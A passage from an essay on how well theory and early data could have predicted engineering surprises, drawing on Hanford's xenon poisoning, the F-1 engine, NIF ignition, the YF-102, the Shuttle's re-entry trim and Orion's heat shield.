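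The first Hanford reactor, the B Reactor, began its power run just after midnight on 27 September 1944. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, it ran normally for about three hours, at a higher power than any earlier reactor had reached. Then the reaction began to weaken. The operators compensated by withdrawing the control rods, which absorb neutrons, but the reaction stopped even with the rods all the way out. Some hours later it recovered without any repair, but when the operators ran the reactor again, the reaction stopped again.

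In the Nuclear Museum's *John Wheeler's Interview* (1965), Wheeler says people at the site proposed that water had leaked into the graphite around the fuel, that something in the river water had coated the tubes, or that nitrogen from the air had collected in the graphite. Wheeler looked at the timing instead. Since the reactor recovered, the absorber had to be something that disappeared within hours, as a radioactive substance would. The reactor had also run normally for some hours before failing, which suggested that fission was producing a harmless substance that slowly turned into the absorber. Wheeler therefore needed a parent and a daughter that both had half-lives of several hours. He found on a chart of the known nuclei that iodine-135, with a half-life of 6.68 hours, decays into xenon-135, with a half-life of 9.13 hours.

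Babcock remembers three candidate pairs, with a team working on each. The physicist Enrico Fermi used the half-lives of the iodine and xenon to calculate how the control rods should have moved, and the result matched the record. This match identified xenon-135 soon after the first shutdown, before anyone had measured its absorption in a laboratory. The rod positions also showed how strong the absorption was. Babcock gives it as about 3.5 million barns, 23 times the limit Wheeler had calculated.

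### The extra tubes

The operators fixed the problem by adding more uranium. The physicists had designed the reactor with 1,500 fuel tubes, but DuPont had built it with 2,004. The operators loaded the outer tubes, which they had left empty, and the reactor gradually climbed to full power.

Several people have received credit for the extra tubes. Wheeler credits George Graves, a DuPont manager who kept a book of possible crises and checked every week what people were doing about them. *Notes on Hanford reactor start up*, a letter in Physics Today, names Graves's colleague Worthington and says that a one-third margin was normal practice in chemical engineering. A member of the physicists' design team told the Nuclear Museum that DuPont's conservative engineers simply filled in the corners of a square block. Babcock recalls arguing for the tubes at a Saturday meeting, mainly because small neutron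 losses kept adding up as the design changed. He compared spare neutrons to money in the bank because they could be used for anything. The change delayed the shield blocks by about a week, and according to Atomic Archive, some scientists complained that DuPont was too cautious.

In all these accounts, DuPont chose the margin without knowing about xenon-135, so the margin's size was partly luck. According to the Physics Today letter, the reactor reached steady power with about 1,950 tubes loaded, including roughly nine-tenths of the extra ones. Wheeler remembered the margin as 25 percent, but that would have provided only 1,875 tubes.

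Wheeler thought that without the extra tubes DuPont would have needed months to build a new reactor, too late for the war. Babcock thought the existing plant would still have run without them, at perhaps 100 megawatts instead of the planned 250. Babcock is probably right, because a reactor at lower power contains less xenon. Even so, the extra tubes saved much of the plant's output when the project was in a great hurry.

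### What better reasoning could have found

The Wrights could have caught the error in k from published work. Published values ranged from 0.0027 to 0.005, and NASA explains that k was hard to measure because air flows unsteadily past a flat plate. The brothers had studied Langley's book before they built anything, so they had already seen a lower value. Over the published range of k, their formula gives a lift of between 131 and 243 pounds. The glider needed 240 pounds, so it would have carried a pilot as planned only if the highest published value was correct.

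They also had a warning from their 1900 glider, which had needed an angle of nearly 20 degrees where the tables gave 3. Wilbur listed Lilienthal's tables among the possible causes, but Chanute reassured him, writing in *Octave Chanute to Wilber Wright* (Chanute, 1900) that he had tested Lilienthal's coefficients on models and found close agreement. That was largely true, but his tests checked c, not k.

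However, even the lowest published k gives 131 pounds, well above the real 80. The rest of the error was mostly in c, and published sources could not have supplied c for a wing nobody had measured. A designer today could calculate much of c. Kochersberger and colleagues found that a computer model of the airflow agreed well with the lift they measured on the reproduction, although the measured drag was much higher than predicted.

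At Hanford, the problem was a missing measurement. Emilio Segrè and Chien-Shiung Wu had reported xenon-135 and its half-life in 1940, according to the FRIB Nuclear Data Group's *Discovery of Nuclides Project*, but nobody had measured how strongly it absorbed neutrons. Theory could not supply the figure either. Wheeler writes that even for uranium, some of the absorption that mattered to reactor designers could not be predicted in detail, and that this was still true when he looked back years later. The best a reasoner could do was point out the gap, as Wheeler did in one memorandum after another. A bolder reasoner might also have given less weight to the 50,000-barn record, because it was the highest value only among nuclei that had been measured, and most of the short-lived fission fragments had not been.

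Reasoning could also have limited the damage in advance. Wheeler and Fermi concluded that in a high-power reactor nearly every xenon-135 nucleus would absorb a neutron. Each nucleus can do so only once, because it then becomes a different nucleus. So however strongly a fission fragment absorbs neutrons, it can remove at most one for each nucleus of it that forms. A designer who knew the share of fissions that produce each fragment could have calculated this upper bound without any absorption data. But a reactor with enough fuel to withstand the worst case for every suspected fragment at once would probably have been impossible to build, so somebody would still have had to guess how many strong absorbers to allow for.

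The obvious remedy for the Wrights was to measure lift themselves, which took only a model wing and a fan. Xenon-135 was far harder to test, because half of any sample is gone in nine hours and only a powerful reactor makes much of it. But a large enough safety margin was impractical for the Wrights. They had nearly doubled the wing area after 1900 "to be on the safe side", but they also planned to fly in a lighter wind, so the forecast lift exceeded the weight by only three pounds. The actual lift was a third of the forecast, and they would have needed over 900 square feet of wing to make up for it, even if the extra wing had weighed nothing.

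Adding margin requires no measurements, so a designer without a laboratory can do it as well as anyone if the builder will pay for it. It worked at Hanford because extra uranium makes up for lost neutrons regardless of what absorbs them, and a third more tubes were enough to cover the shortfall. It also helped that the reactor failed by stopping, so the operators could study the record, load more fuel and start it again.

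## Known physics that could not be computed: rocket combustion and laser fusion

At Hanford, one laboratory measurement would have replaced the guesswork about xenon-135. No single measurement would have solved the problem in two later projects, the F-1 rocket engine and the National Ignition Facility, a giant laser for fusion experiments in California. The engineers who developed the F-1 in the 1950s and 1960s knew the laws of gas flow and combustion, and the physicists who built the laser facility knew most of the laws that applied to its experiments. But neither group could solve the equations accurately enough to tell whether a given design would work.

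### Why correct equations are not enough

One obstacle is turbulence. Fast-moving gas breaks up into swirls, which break up into smaller swirls, and the smallest ones control how quickly fuel and oxygen mix. A simulation divides the gas into cells and cannot represent a swirl smaller than a cell. Halving the width of the cells requires eight times as many cells and twice as many time steps, so the amount of computation rises 16-fold. The F-1's combustion chamber was about a metre across, and the finest mixing in such an engine happens over roughly a hundredth of a millimetre. A cubic metre holds a thousand trillion cells of that size. Engineers therefore compute the larger swirls and use approximate rules for the rest.

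The other obstacle is that some small flaws grow. If someone turns a full glass of water upside down, air pressure is strong enough to hold the water up, but any ripple on the surface grows until the water falls out. A ripple that grows at a steady rate reaches

final size = starting size × eⁿ

where n is the growth rate multiplied by the time available. With n = 7, the ripple becomes about 1,100 times larger. A designer whose value of n is 10 percent too low will predict 545 times, half the true figure. An error in the starting size carries straight through to the result, and nobody can measure the flaws in a device that does not exist yet.

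### Unstable combustion in the F-1

Five F-1 engines powered the first stage of the Saturn V, the rocket that took the Apollo astronauts to the Moon. Each produced about 1.5 million pounds of thrust by burning kerosene with liquid oxygen, both of which entered the combustion chamber through a plate full of holes called the injector. Such burning is never perfectly even, and a local burst sends a pressure wave across the chamber. The wave disturbs the spray and changes how quickly the droplets burn. If the extra burning happens where the pressure is already high, it strengthens the wave, which can grow more violent with each pass, a process engineers call combustion instability.

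The wave's pitch is easier to predict than its growth, because it matches one of the chamber's natural tones, around 450 to 540 cycles per second in the F-1. The wave grows if the burning adds energy to it faster than other processes remove it. Oefelein and Yang (1993), in *Comprehensive Review of Liquid-Propellant Combustion Instabilities in F-1 Engines*, explain why it was so hard to predict whether this would happen. Jets break into droplets, the droplets evaporate, and the vapour burns in turbulent gas. These processes all affect one another, at very different sizes and speeds. When the gains and losses are nearly equal, a small error in calculating either one can change the prediction from stable to unstable.

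Rocketdyne, the manufacturer, based the first F-1 injectors on those of the E-1, an earlier engine with up to 300,000 pounds of thrust. Between January 1959 and May 1960, its engineers fired full-scale F-1 hardware 44 times at a million pounds of thrust. In 20 of those tests, combustion instability began spontaneously, with pressure swings larger than the average chamber pressure, and the injector face burned. According to HistoryNet, uneven combustion had been easy to fix in most earlier engines but was harder to fix in the F-1 because of its size.

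The same earlier experience was a good guide to other parts of the design. Oefelein and Yang report that the designers chose the shape of the chamber and nozzle with high confidence in the engine's performance. The designers could predict the engine's thrust but could not predict whether it would survive.

### Bombs in the combustion chamber

After several more failures, an all-out programme called Project First began in October 1962 and ran until September 1966, when the F-1 engine qualified for crewed flights. The programme accounted for about 2,000 of the engine's roughly 3,200 full-scale tests.

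Even when a design ran smoothly, engineers needed a way to check that it always would. *U.S. Manned Rocket Propulsion Evolution* describes how Rocketdyne set off a small bomb inside the engine soon after it reached full thrust. The standard charge held less than a gram of powder but produced a pressure disturbance about as large as the average pressure in the chamber. The engineers then measured how long the disturbance took to die away, and found that it never did in the three designs the project started with.

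The injector that the engineers chose in June 1963 shows why the bombs were necessary. It ran for 11,040 seconds, just over three hours, without becoming unstable by itself, but it did not reliably recover when a bomb disturbed it. The smooth running had shown only that nothing in those three hours had disturbed the engine strongly enough to make it unstable.

Theory helped the engineers decide what to try. Researchers at Princeton had found that a spinning wave could sustain itself if most of the fuel burned close to the injector. Larger fuel holes slow the fuel and make bigger drops, which burn farther away. The engineers enlarged the holes in one injector that had never recovered, and it then recovered in 420 milliseconds on average. A second enlargement cut the average to 200 milliseconds. The spread among individual results was almost as large as the averages themselves, and it was unclear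 at first whether the wider streams or the slower fuel had caused the improvement.

Other changes had drawbacks that appeared only in test firings. Baffles, metal walls standing on the face of the injector, reduced the pressure swings from about 150 percent of the average pressure to 65 percent, so the engine was less likely to suffer serious damage. But the engine with baffles became unstable on its own more often. A ring around the edge of the injector had stopped the instability in the E-1, and in 25 tests on the F-1 it damped the pressure swings set off by every bomb in under 20 milliseconds. However, it lowered the specific impulse, a measure of how much thrust an engine gets from its propellant, to 239 seconds, below the 260 the F-1 needed.

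The project tried 14 injector patterns and 15 baffle arrangements, but more than 90 percent of its tests went into one pattern and its variants, so most of the 2,000 firings refined a single design. A careful designer in 1959 could have expected trouble, because the E-1 had already suffered from instability, and could have favoured baffles despite some loss of performance. But nobody could have worked out on paper which injector would be both stable and efficient enough to reach the Moon.

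In 1993 Oefelein and Yang still considered full-scale engine tests the largest and most reliable source of data for designers. Since then, simulations that compute the larger swirls in the flow and approximate the smaller ones have reproduced instabilities in small laboratory engines. These simulations help explain instabilities that have already been observed, but showing that a new full-size engine will be stable is much harder, so manufacturers still fire their engines to find out.

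Sometimes physicists can calculate an effect only decades after an experiment reveals it. In 1982 they found that plasma, the hot electrically charged gas in fusion machines, suddenly holds its heat much better once the heating power passes a threshold. *Physicists Finally Solve a 40-Year-Old Mystery About Fusion Plasma* (Lee, 2026) reports that a Swiss group has now published a model that reliably predicts this threshold. Someone designing a fusion machine in 1990 could have used the effect only because experimenters had already found it by accident.

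### The ignition campaign of 2009 to 2012

The National Ignition Facility, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, uses lasers to produce fusion. Its 192 beams enter a metal cylinder the size of a pencil eraser and heat the inside until it fills with X-rays. The X-rays blast away the outer layer of a capsule about 2 millimetres wide, and the rest implodes and squeezes the hydrogen fuel inside. If the fuel gets hot and dense enough, its nuclei fuse into helium, which heats the fuel further and causes more fusion. Ignition here means the fuel releases more energy than the laser delivered.

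Many people expected ignition soon after the laser started operating in 2009. Proponents had virtually assured it, according to the American Institute of Physics's *National Ignition Facility May Never Ignite, DOE Admits* (2016). But *Nuclear Weapons*, an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, reported that independent experts thought ignition unlikely at the first attempt, which the laboratory had scheduled for late 2010. According to *Review of the National Ignition Campaign 2009-2012*, the laboratory's own scientists had to set specifications for the laser and target while aware that they did not know all the physics or all the properties of the materials.

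By September 2011 the best shot had produced 6 × 10¹⁴ neutrons from 1.6 megajoules of laser energy, according to Physics Today's *NIF ignition milestone remains elusive with 10 months to go* (2011). Each fusion reaction releases one neutron and 17.6 million electronvolts, so the fuel released about 1.7 kilojoules, roughly a thousandth of the laser energy. The campaign ended on 30 September 2012 without ignition.

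The size of the miss depends on which prediction one uses. The campaign had hoped to get 5 to 10 times the laser's energy, and 1.7 kilojoules is less than 1/4,000 of that. But the physicists had also adjusted their simulations to fit the early shots, and the best results reached 20 percent of the values these adjusted simulations predicted. Marinak and Lamb (2012), in *Report from the Integrated Modeling Panel*, put the shortfall from the adjusted simulations at a factor of several to 10.

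Heating by helium explains much of the gap between these figures. Fuel that falls slightly short of the required conditions doesn't get the extra heat or the fusion it would have caused, so two designs that look similar on most measurements can differ enormously in the energy they release. By mid-2012 the fuel had reached 85 percent of the required density, measured through the thickness of the compressed fuel, but only a third to a half of the required pressure.

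### What was wrong with the simulations

*External Review of the National Ignition Campaign* (Crandall, 2012) summarised the views of outside experts who had examined the results. They praised the laser, the targets and the instruments but faulted the simulations, which had predicted that the existing designs would ignite or at least heat themselves substantially.

*Indirect-Drive Ignition at NIF* (Rosen, 2014), a review talk by a Livermore physicist, blamed three problems. First, conditions inside the cylinder were more complicated than expected, and the X-rays drove the capsule less strongly. Second, the X-rays pushed on the capsule unevenly. Third, small flaws grew as the capsule imploded until shell material mixed into the fuel, and this happened at lower implosion speeds than the simulations had predicted.

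The physicists could not at first tell whether they had the wrong growth rate or the wrong starting flaws. The simulations came closer to the data when the capsule's surface was set to four times its measured roughness. Rosen called this a "fudge" that stood in for something unexplained. Researchers later found that the thin film holding the capsule in place also introduced flaws, which no measurement of the surface's roughness would have revealed. Even three-dimensional simulations that included every known effect did not reproduce the amount of mixing in one of the worst shots.

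More computing would have helped. Marinak and Lamb wrote that running thousands of simulations of the whole target was impractical in 2012, even in two dimensions. But they also found that researchers were using the models far outside the range in which anyone had tested them. On earlier lasers, the simulations had matched the temperature in the cylinder to within 10 percent. The new targets involved about 100 times as much energy as those at the earlier Nova laser, and reached densities, temperatures and pressures that no previous laser could produce.

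One of the first corrections, based on one kind of target, failed on the next. In 2009, shots with empty cylinders produced more X-rays than the old model predicted, so the physicists adopted a more detailed model that fitted better. For the ignition targets, which had gas in the cylinder, the new model overpredicted peak X-ray power by about 13 percent.

The physicists had to adjust the calculated X-ray drive by up to 60 percent to match the implosions at all, using a factor that changed during the shot and had no physical explanation. Better data on how the shell material behaves under pressure reduced this to about 20 percent, so part of the error was in the input data. The adjusted simulations agreed well with the capsule's measured speed, thickness and density, but still got the energy wrong. Marinak and Lamb thought several things were probably wrong at once, and that fixing some of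 them would make the simulations fit the data less well. Someone who judged each change by whether it improved the fit might therefore have rejected a correct one. Marinak and Lamb recommended separate experiments, each designed to test a single process.

### From kilojoules to megajoules

An early improvement came from making the implosion easier to calculate. The physicists changed the timing of the laser pulse so that flaws would grow less, giving up some of the performance that a perfect implosion could have reached, much as baffles reduced the F-1's thrust. By 2014, according to Rosen, the energy output had risen more than tenfold, and helium heating had doubled the output of the best shots. A cautious designer could have chosen this pulse timing from the start without new measurements, but the output was still only a few tens of kilojoules.

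In 2016 the agency that funds the facility wrote that the question was whether the laser could reach ignition, not when, and that the simulations were missing necessary physics. AIP also quotes Stephen Bodner, a former head of laser fusion research at the US Naval Research Laboratory, who felt vindicated because he had predicted in 1995 that plasma instabilities would prevent ignition. He had identified a real obstacle 14 years before the laser started operating, but the experimenters later found ways around it and reached ignition.

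Estimates of the laser energy needed for ignition were also wrong, first too low and then too high. According to *Quantification of Unknown Unknowns in Astronomy and Physics* (2022), physicists had once predicted ignition at about 1 megajoule, and by 2022 the estimates had risen to between 5 and 10 megajoules. That December, the National Ignition Facility achieved ignition with 2.05 megajoules.

| Shot | Laser energy (megajoules) | Fusion energy (megajoules) | Fusion ÷ laser |
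|---|---|---|---|
| September 2011 | 1.6 | 0.0017 | 0.001 |
| August 2021 | 1.9 | 1.35 | 0.71 |
| December 2022 | 2.05 | 3.15 | 1.54 |
| April 2025 | 2.08 | 8.6 | 4.13 |

Nuclear News' *National Ignition Facility experiment achieves record-breaking yield* (2021) reported that the August 2021 shot gave eight times as much energy as shots that spring and 25 times the 2018 record. For the December 2022 shot, the designers raised the laser energy by 8 percent and thickened the capsule's shell, and the fusion energy more than doubled. According to AIP's *A look back at over a decade of inertial confinement fusion experiments* (2026), the facility team credits its progress to better models and three-dimensional simulations, as well as better instruments, better capsules and a more powerful laser.

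The April 2025 shot, still the record in March 2026, produced 8.6 megajoules from a design that had earlier given 5. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) attributes the improvement to a better target and better delivery of the laser energy. No single number could have been a good forecast for both shots. The laboratory is also planning an upgrade to 2.6 megajoules of laser energy, which it says would make more than 30 megajoules of fusion energy possible. That would be over three times the record from a quarter more laser energy, and nobody can check the claim until the upgrade is finished.

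### The forecast before the December 2022 shot

A few days before the December 2022 shot, a team at Livermore gave the laboratory's leaders a forecast based on simulations and machine learning. The team put the chance of ignition at 50.2 percent. The same method gave 17.3 percent for the August 2021 design.

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *High-performance computing, AI and cognitive simulation helped LLNL conquer fusion ignition* and a conference abstract, *Predicting N221204 observables from an ensemble of N210808 simulations*, explain how it worked. The laboratory had repeated the August 2021 shot several times with the same design. The team compared the results with large numbers of simulations to infer which imperfections, such as uneven implosion and mixing, had reduced the energy of each shot, and by how much. This showed how much the imperfections varied from shot to shot.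 The team then assumed that the new design would have the same imperfections, slightly changed.

Simulating every combination would have taken too long, so the team used a much faster neural network that approximated the simulation. The network had been trained on simulations of the 2021 design, and the team adapted it using a small set of new simulations at the higher laser energy, a technique known as transfer learning. The adapted network converted the range of likely imperfections into a range of likely fusion energies, and about half of that range was above the 2.05 megajoules the laser would deliver.

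The most often quoted probability is above 70 percent. The team's 2025 paper in *Science*, *Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility with physics-informed deep learning*, gives that figure for a prediction made before the experiment, and Gizmodo's *Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success* gives 74 percent. But the laboratory's account from soon after the shot and the conference abstract both give about 50 percent, so that figure is safer to treat as a blind prediction.

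The shot cannot show which figure was better, because ignition is only about one and a half times as likely if the true chance was 74 percent as if it was 50. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 74 percent chance happen about 74 times in 100, and checking that takes many forecasts. Kelli Humbird, one of the team's physicists, said at the time that one good prediction does not validate a model. The method also predicted the spread of results from later shots of the same design, which is some further evidence in its favour.

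The forecast is good evidence that simulations can predict the next step once experiments have corrected them, but much weaker evidence about what a designer could do without experiments. The new design was a modest change from one that the laboratory had already fired several times, and the estimate of the imperfections came from those shots. Livermore's physicists had tried something closer to prediction without experiments before 2010, when they had data from smaller lasers and powerful simulations, including an earlier version of the HYDRA program that the 2022 team used, but no ignition shots. They predicted ignition, but the experiments that followed produced only a thousandth of the laser's energy.

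Computers and simulations also improved a great deal over those years, which complicates the comparison. An AI with enough computing power might have run the later three-dimensional simulations in 2009 and noticed how sensitive the first design was to small flaws. It could then have recommended a gentler implosion. But to estimate the probability of ignition, it would still have had to guess how large the flaws would be in capsules that nobody had yet imploded.

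## Flight conditions beyond the data: the sound barrier and re-entry

The laser fusion physicists lacked computing power, and they were also using their models far outside the range in which anyone had tested them. Aerospace engineers face the same problem whenever they design something to fly faster than before. In 1953 the American manufacturer Convair flew the YF-102, a prototype fighter designed to be supersonic, but it could not pass the speed of sound in level flight. In 1981, on the Space Shuttle's first return from orbit, with two astronauts aboard, its nose tended to pitch up more strongly than predicted. In 2022 NASA's Orion capsule lost pieces of its heat shield on the way back from the Moon. In all three cases, the engineers relied on methods or tests that had worked under different conditions.

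### Why drag rises near the speed of sound

An aircraft's Mach number is its speed divided by the speed of sound. The rocket-powered Bell X-1 passed Mach 1 in 1947, but military aircraft needed jet engines, which had less power to spare. According to Wallace's *The Whitcomb Area Rule*, a chapter of a NASA history, model tests showed drag rising so sharply near Mach 1 that even the industry's best designs would not exceed that speed.

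At first, wind tunnels could not show why. Near the speed of sound, the air chokes in the gap between the model and the tunnel walls and cannot go any faster. The best tunnel at Langley, a government aeronautics laboratory in Virginia, gave reliable data only up to Mach 0.95. Researchers instead dropped instrumented shapes from a bomber, fixed small test wings to a diving fighter, and launched models on rockets, each at about 100 times the cost of a tunnel test. In 1950 Langley's engineers solved the choking problem by adding slots to the tunnel walls.

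Late the next year Richard Whitcomb, a young engineer at Langley, used the new tunnel to test a model with swept-back wings. Photographs showed that the shock waves, abrupt jumps in air pressure, were larger than anyone had expected. They accounted for the extra drag, but Whitcomb did not yet know what caused them.

The cause is the way air makes room for an aircraft. Imagine the air flowing past in tubes, each with a cross-section A, carrying air at speed V and Mach number M. Then, for small changes,

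(change in A) ÷ A = (M² − 1) × (change in V) ÷ V

At Mach 0.5, a tube of air flowing past a wing narrows by 0.75 percent when the air speeds up by 1 percent, which leaves room for the wing. At Mach 0.95 the same increase in speed narrows the tube by only 0.1 percent, and at Mach 1 it does not narrow it at all. The wing then has to push whole tubes aside, and the disturbance spreads far in every direction. Adolf Busemann, a German aerodynamicist who had moved to Langley after the war, compared these tubes to pipes of fixed width in a talk that Whitcomb attended.

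Soon afterwards, while thinking about the pipes, Whitcomb realised that near Mach 1 the wings and fuselage have to be treated as one shape. His area rule says that the aircraft's total cross-section should rise and fall smoothly from nose to tail. Suppose a fuselage has a cross-section of 3 square metres and the wings add 1 square metre where they join it. The fuselage should then narrow to about 2 square metres at that point to keep the total at 3, which gives it a waist like a Coke bottle. In early 1952 Whitcomb tested models with such waists and found that they cut the extra drag from the wings near Mach 1 by about 60 percent.

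Designers had overlooked this partly because of an older, correct result. In the nineteenth century the physicist Ernst Mach had shown that a bullet shape had the least drag, and for decades designers copied it for fuselages. When drag was too high near Mach 1, they tried to improve other parts of the aircraft. But a bullet has no wings, so the best shape for a bullet need not be the best for a fuselage with wings.

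### The wind-tunnel warning about the YF-102

Convair gave its new fighter triangular wings, a straight fuselage and the most powerful jet engine available. In mid-August 1952, its engineers went to Langley to watch tests of a model. The tests indicated that the drag might be too high for the aircraft to pass Mach 1. The engineers asked for suggestions, and Whitcomb explained the area rule to them a month before he issued his first report on it, which was classified.

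Over the following months the engineers worked with Whitcomb on a modified design, but Convair kept building the original. It had promised the Air Force two prototypes and was already setting up a production line in San Diego, so changing the design would have caused delay and expense. By October 1953 the modified model met the Air Force's requirements in the tunnel. That same month, the first prototype of the original design was severely damaged on its maiden flight. The second took off in January 1954. Even with its afterburner on, the YF-102 reached only Mach 0.98, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Richard Whitcomb’s Triple Play*. Wallace writes that the 1952 tunnel tests had largely predicted the flight results.

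The Air Force then threatened to cancel the contract. Convair stopped its production line and built a redesigned prototype, the F-102A, in 117 working days. In December 1954 the prototype passed Mach 1 while still climbing after take-off. Wallace credits the area rule with increasing speed by about 25 percent, which would take an aircraft from Mach 0.98 to just over Mach 1.2.

Another manufacturer, Grumman, acted on the same information much sooner. It sent engineers to Langley two weeks after receiving Whitcomb's report and had him review its fighter design before construction began. That aircraft, the Tiger, passed Mach 1 in level flight without its afterburner in August 1954. Grumman had no prototype or production line to lose, which suggests that Convair's commitments mattered more than any weakness in the evidence. Still, the 1952 tests indicated only that the drag might be too high,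 and the improved tunnel was only two years old. Convair therefore had some reason to doubt the result, but much less reason to prepare for production before testing the aircraft in flight.

The warning was therefore available from a measurement 14 months before the first flight. A designer without a wind tunnel would have had to find the area rule in theory. Wallace reports that people later recognised the rule as implicit in W. D. Hayes's 1947 doctoral thesis on supersonic flow. Neither Hayes nor others working with similar equations had noticed it. The German aerodynamicist Dietrich Küchemann had designed a fighter with a waist in 1944, but he was trying to match the direction of the airflow over swept wings, not to smooth the total cross-section.

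A thorough reader of the mathematics might therefore have discovered the area rule before the tunnel existed. This is encouraging for AI that has to rely on reasoning alone, although it is much easier to find a rule in a thesis when one knows what to look for. The simplified equations of the 1940s were also least reliable near Mach 1. Someone who derived the rule from them would have had a good reason to try a waisted fuselage, but little basis for estimating how much it would reduce drag.

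### The Space Shuttle's first return from orbit

The Space Shuttle's first flight to orbit, launched on 12 April 1981, carried two astronauts, John Young and Robert Crippen. It was also the first full-scale test of re-entry. In 1977 pilots had released a prototype from the back of an airliner and glided it to a landing, but those flights were far too slow to test re-entry conditions. For the fastest part of the return, at up to about 25 times the speed of sound, the engineers depended on wind tunnels and calculations.

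At lift-off, the pressure wave from the ignition of the solid-fuel boosters was much stronger than the engineers had predicted, so NASA changed the launch pad's water system before the next flight to weaken the wave.

The error on the way down was in the craft's predicted balance. The Shuttle re-entered belly first with its nose raised, and the air pushing on the belly could tilt the nose up or down. Engineers express this tilting effect as a coefficient, the turning force divided by the product of the oncoming air's pressure, the wing area and the wing's average width from front to back. *Experimental and Computational Analysis of Shuttle Orbiter Hypersonic Trim Anomaly* (Brauckmann, Paulson and Weilmuenster, 1995) gives the error in this coefficient as about 0.03 in the nose-up direction. That is roughly the effect of the air pushing on the craft a third of a metre further forward than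 predicted, or about 1 percent of the Shuttle's 37-metre length.

A vehicle still has to correct a small error in balance throughout the fast part of its descent. The Shuttle did this mainly with its body flap, a hinged panel under the engines. Lowering the flap into the airflow pushed the tail up and the nose down. By the usual account, the flap had to swing about twice as far as the engineers had predicted.

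Brauckmann and colleagues list three possible causes: the high Mach number itself, friction between the air and the craft's surface, and changes in the air at high temperature. Each might have altered the pressure on the body, made the flap less effective, or both. As with the Wrights' 1901 glider, the flight data showed only the combined effect, which was not enough to identify the cause. To separate the causes, researchers at Langley tested models in several wind tunnels, one of which used a heavy gas, tetrafluoromethane, to imitate a property of very hot air.

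### Hot air in flight and cold air in the tunnel

The main cause was the high-temperature chemistry of the air. During re-entry, the shock wave in front of the craft heats the air by thousands of degrees. The molecules vibrate strongly and some of them break apart, which takes up energy that would otherwise make the air hotter still. The air therefore stays cooler and packs more tightly. The most that a shock wave can compress a gas is

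(γ + 1) ÷ (γ − 1)

where γ, the ratio of specific heats, depends on how the gas stores energy. For ordinary air γ is 1.4, so the limit is a factor of 6. If hot air behaves like a gas with a γ of 1.2, the limit is 11. A change of this kind alters how the pressure varies along the belly. On the Shuttle, it reduced the push near the tail, so the nose tended to rise.

Wind tunnels had missed this because they reproduced the Mach number but not the heat. Sound travels more slowly in cold air, so a tunnel can reach a high Mach number with cold air moving at a modest speed. A Mach 10 tunnel may blow air at about 1.4 kilometres per second, whereas the Shuttle re-entered at about 7.5. Energy increases with the square of speed, so each kilogram of air hit the Shuttle with nearly 30 times as much energy as in the tunnel. *Navier-Stokes simulations of Orbiter aerodynamic characteristics including pitch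 trim and bodyflap* (1994) attributed the nose-up error to gas chemistry that the ground facilities had not simulated. The fallout forecast for the Castle tests, which was scaled up from a smaller trial, likewise left out a process that had not occurred in that trial.

The error was not fatal because the flap could move much further than the engineers expected to need. Movable surfaces on the wings could also help control the nose. As with the extra fuel tubes at Hanford, the margin worked only because the error fell within it. If the designers had allowed the flap only 50% more movement than forecast, it would have reached its limit and left the wing surfaces to make up the difference.

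The data behind the engineers' forecast did not include the effect, although the underlying physics was known. Researchers had studied gases at these temperatures since at least the 1960s, but they could not yet calculate the flow of chemically reacting air around the whole craft accurately enough. By 1994 they could, and their calculations came within 5 percent of the forces measured in flight and within 10 percent of the body flap positions.

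That makes the Shuttle a good case for the value of more computing. An AI with modern computers and only the laboratory data available in 1980 might well have predicted the nose-up tendency. But in 1994 the researchers already knew what had happened in flight and checked their calculation against flight data, so they would have noticed if they had left something out. Without that check, engineers in 1980 would have had to decide whether to trust such a calculation over the wind tunnel results.

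### Missing pieces of Orion's heat shield

Orion is the capsule that carries astronauts in Artemis, NASA's programme to return people to the Moon. It first flew around the Moon without a crew, on the Artemis I mission, and returned in December 2022. The cabin temperature stayed comfortable, but charred material had come off the heat shield in places where the engineers expected it to wear away gradually, leaving some holes more than an inch deep. NASA Office of Inspector General (2024) reported more than 100 such places and listed the heat shield among the problems that posed significant risks to crew safety.

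The shield is made to burn. *Artemisa II* (Marín, 2026) describes its material, Avcoat, as an epoxy resin containing silica fibres and tiny glass spheres. Heat breaks down the resin, leaving a layer of char on the outside and releasing gases that carry much of the heat away. If the gases can't escape through the char, pressure builds up underneath it.

Avcoat had a good record, but NASA had changed the way it made the shield. For the Apollo missions and Orion's first test flight in 2014, workers injected the material by hand into the cells of a honeycomb. For Artemis I, NASA used 186 separately moulded blocks, which were easier to make and inspect but turned out to let less gas through. Orion also re-entered more slowly in 2014, at 9 kilometres per second according to *Post-Flight Assessment of Avcoat Thermal Protection System for the Exploration Flight Test-1*, whereas a capsule returning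 from the Moon comes in at about 11 and has about 50% more energy to lose. The 2014 flight was therefore a full-scale test of a shield with a different structure, under milder conditions.

In December 2024 NASA explained what had happened. Orion had used a skip entry, in which the capsule dips into the upper atmosphere, rises out of it, and comes down again. This lets it fly further and gives more choice of landing site. The heating eased between the two dips, but the shield was still hot enough inside to produce gas. Most of the Avcoat was not permeable, so the gas built up until the material cracked and pieces of char broke off.

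Before the flight, NASA tried to reproduce the skip on the ground with arc jets, machines that blast a sample with electrically heated gas. But the tests used much higher heating rates than the capsule met in flight. Strong heating quickly turns Avcoat into permeable char, so the gas escaped in the tests. In flight, the weaker heating formed char more slowly while gas continued to collect. The milder conditions therefore did more damage to Orion's shield. This contradicts an assumption behind much engineering testing, that a part that survives harsher conditions than it will meet in use will also survive milder ones.

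Other mistakes contributed to the failure to predict the damage. Amit Kshatriya, who ran NASA's Moon to Mars programme office, told reporters there had been many "little links in the error chain". The Space Review reports that the changed geometry of the blocks was one.

### How much NASA could have known before Artemis I

Before the flight, NASA engineers had identified some areas of the heat shield where the Avcoat was permeable. When they examined about 200 samples after the flight, they found no cracking or loss of char in those areas. NASA had recorded the variation in permeability by 2022, but nobody had recognised how much it mattered.

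NASA's engineers could also have spotted the mismatch in heating on paper. They had planned the skip entry, so they could estimate how much the heating would ease between the dips and compare that with the rates in the ground tests. A reviewer who asked what would happen to the gas during the gentler phase would have been close to finding the problem. NASA's forecast applied a rule for how Avcoat vents gas to conditions outside the rule's tested range, so it did not meet Oliver and colleagues' condition for reliability.

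Even if engineers had found the gap, they would still have had to measure how much gas the new blocks release and let through, and how much pressure the material can stand, to know whether the shield would crack. NASA's investigators ran 121 tests in eight campaigns after the flight, and they could demonstrate the cracking on the ground only after the arc jets were improved. With more thought before 2022, engineers could have asked the right question and warned that the existing tests did not answer it, but they probably could not have predicted 100 holes.

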